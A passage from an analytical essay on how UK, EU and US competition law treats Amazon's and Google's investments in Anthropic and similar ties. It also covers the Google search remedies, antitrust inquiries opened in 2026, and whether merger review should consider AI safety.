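FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak supported publishing the staff's study but objected to its section on possible harms. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Holyoak joined, Ferguson argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip that section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He became the agency's chairman a few days later. His objection is fair as a criticism of the study's predictions, but it doesn't affect the list of rights, which the staff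 took largely from the companies' own documents.

### Google's stake in the search case

The most direct threat to an investor's stake came from the US antitrust case over Google's search business. In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and search advertising. That November the Justice Department proposed remedies that could have forced Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic.

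Google's AI investments were relevant to the case because chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. The judge, Amit Mehta, had suggested he was open to remedies covering AI for this reason, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *U.S. Drops Bid to Make Google Sell A.I. Investments in Antitrust Case*, a blog post. If Google owned part of its most promising challengers, it might have less reason to compete with them. But a forced sale could have hurt Anthropic by putting a large block of its shares on the market while it was trying to raise money.

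The Justice Department dropped the demand in March 2025. Verdict, a business news site, reported that the department wanted to avoid unintended consequences for the AI sector and asked instead that Google notify the antitrust agencies in advance.

In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and restricted its conduct instead, including by banning exclusive contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). The ban also covers the Gemini app, so Google can't pay phone makers to carry only its chatbot. Mehta explained the detailed terms that December in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

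Google was free to keep its Anthropic shares and buy more, as it did in 2026. The ban on exclusive contracts may help rival labs more than Google selling its stake would have, because it preserves a way for all of them to reach customers.

### Cases opened in 2026

The main antitrust cases that Bologa describes in December 2026 concern chips and the distribution of models. The FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm, which designs processors, is using its control over essential designs to gain an advantage in selling data centre chips. The Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the department is examining whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI.

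European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open to other companies' chips. But Bologa notes that Hugging Face's annual revenue, about $150 million, is too low to trigger an EU merger review automatically. In 2024 the Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an even smaller company, after Italy referred the deal. Nvidia challenged that review, and an EU court is due to rule in December. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review purchases of small AI companies. The ruling would matter little for Amazon's or Google's stake in Anthropic, because neither stake appears to give its holder decisive influence.

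Other inquiries concern the labs' conduct, not who owns shares in them. At the end of September the FTC opened a broad investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a Washington Post report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026). Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) describes it as an inquiry into harm to consumers. In December the two labs were also expected to face EU investigations over incidents last summer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026).

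### Would the tests give a different answer now?

The investments and contracts have grown enormously since the British and American reviews. The earlier figures below come from the CMA and the FTC.

| | At the time of the reviews | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment in Anthropic | $4 billion (CMA), $8 billion (FTC) | $18 billion |
| Google's investment in Anthropic | About $2.6 billion | About $33 billion |
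| Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon | At least $4 billion | At least $110 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum spending with Google | At least $3 billion | At least $121.3 billion |
| Anthropic's turnover | No more than £70 million in the UK | $33.2 billion worldwide in nine months |

Anthropic would almost certainly pass the British size test now. At the exchange rate the CMA used in 2024, £100 million is about $126 million, or 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Google would probably also qualify by the newer route because of its share of the UK search market.

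The result would therefore depend on whether Google has influence over Anthropic. The CMA's main reasons for finding that it had none still hold. Google's shares carry no votes, the founders now control the general shareholder vote, and Anthropic buys compute from more suppliers than before. Anthropic also has far more cash, so Google's money gives Google less leverage. The minimum-spend commitment suggests more influence, because Anthropic can't easily move that spending to another supplier, but it also obliges Google to supply the capacity. The CMA would probably reach the same conclusion, though with less confidence.

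Amazon's case is more open because the CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. If the CMA now concluded that Amazon's shares, notes and supply of compute together gave it that influence, Amazon could reply that it already had it by 2024, when Anthropic was too small for a review, and that nothing had changed since. Microsoft's case ended on similar reasoning. An investor can therefore avoid review at first because the lab is too small, and later because the investor's influence hasn't changed.

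British law partly addresses this problem by letting the CMA treat purchases made within two years as a single deal, dated to the last purchase. Some of Amazon's notes converted into stock at the November listing, and Google bought another $10 billion of stock. If either counts as a step towards influence, the CMA has until about 20 March 2027 to act.

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI has probably fallen since the CMA's decision, because Microsoft has given up its exclusive licence and its first right to supply new compute. The British decisions don't cover Amazon's new promise to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. That investment could give Amazon some influence, particularly if the two companies had to agree on whether OpenAI had reached the technological milestone.

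The EU is unlikely to change its conclusion, because although both labs now probably exceed the turnover threshold, no strategic investor is publicly known to have a veto over either lab's budget or business plan.

The American test leaves the most room for a different result, because a large non-voting stake can be unlawful without any control. Amazon's and Google's stakes clearly resemble du Pont's in General Motors. Both companies own shares in Anthropic, a customer that has promised each of them more than $100 billion of business, and the FTC's documents suggest that cloud companies saw investment and spending as linked. But General Motors' purchases shut other suppliers out of much of the market for car paint and fabrics, while Anthropic also buys from Microsoft, SpaceXAI and others. Google's money has also helped create a strong competitor to Google. On the public evidence, the government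 would probably lose a case against either stake today. Evidence that Amazon or Google had denied chips to other labs to protect its investment could change that.

The rule on shared directors applies to fewer ties between investors and AI labs than it once did. FTC staff noted that one person had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. That person, Reid Hoffman, left OpenAI's board in 2023. Amazon and Google can't elect anyone to Anthropic's board.

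### Should merger reviews consider safety?

Merger law protects competition, and authorities measure harm to competition by its effects on prices, quality, choice and innovation. US courts have been especially reluctant to weigh anything else. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that a merger that lessens competition is unlawful even if it brings wider social benefits. In 1978 it struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court left Congress to decide whether competition was bad for safety.

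A competition authority could consider safety to some extent under existing law, because companies can compete on safety as they do on other aspects of quality. In 2016 the European Commission treated privacy this way when it reviewed Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn. If a large company bought a lab known for careful testing and weakened that testing, customers would lose something they valued. This reasoning covers only safety that customers care about, so it would miss a risk that falls mainly on people who never use the product.

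Lawmakers could cover those risks by adding safety to the grounds for reviewing a deal. Britain already lets ministers intervene in mergers to protect media plurality or financial stability. A separate 2021 law lets them review investments in AI companies for national security, even when the investor gains only material influence. The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring used charity law to attach safety conditions. Competition authorities have a practical advantage because they can demand to see private contracts before an investor's influence becomes hard to undo.

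The main difficulty is that nobody knows which deals make AI safer. An authority that relied on the race model of Armstrong and colleagues would have welcomed Google's stake in Anthropic when Google was behind, but might have blocked the investment that made Anthropic a third strong competitor. Two leading labs could also argue that merging would improve safety, and customers would pay higher prices even if it didn't.

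A merger review happens once, while labs make decisions about new models every few months. Merger review would also not cover Google DeepMind, because Google funds it without selling shares in it. Rules on testing and releasing models would apply to every lab, whoever owned it, and specialists could enforce them.

Those are good reasons to keep a general safety test out of merger law. It would be easier to defend a narrower rule that requires investors to disclose any contract term affecting when or how a lab releases a model. Nearly two years after the FTC's staff described such a term, the public still doesn't know which lab agreed to it.
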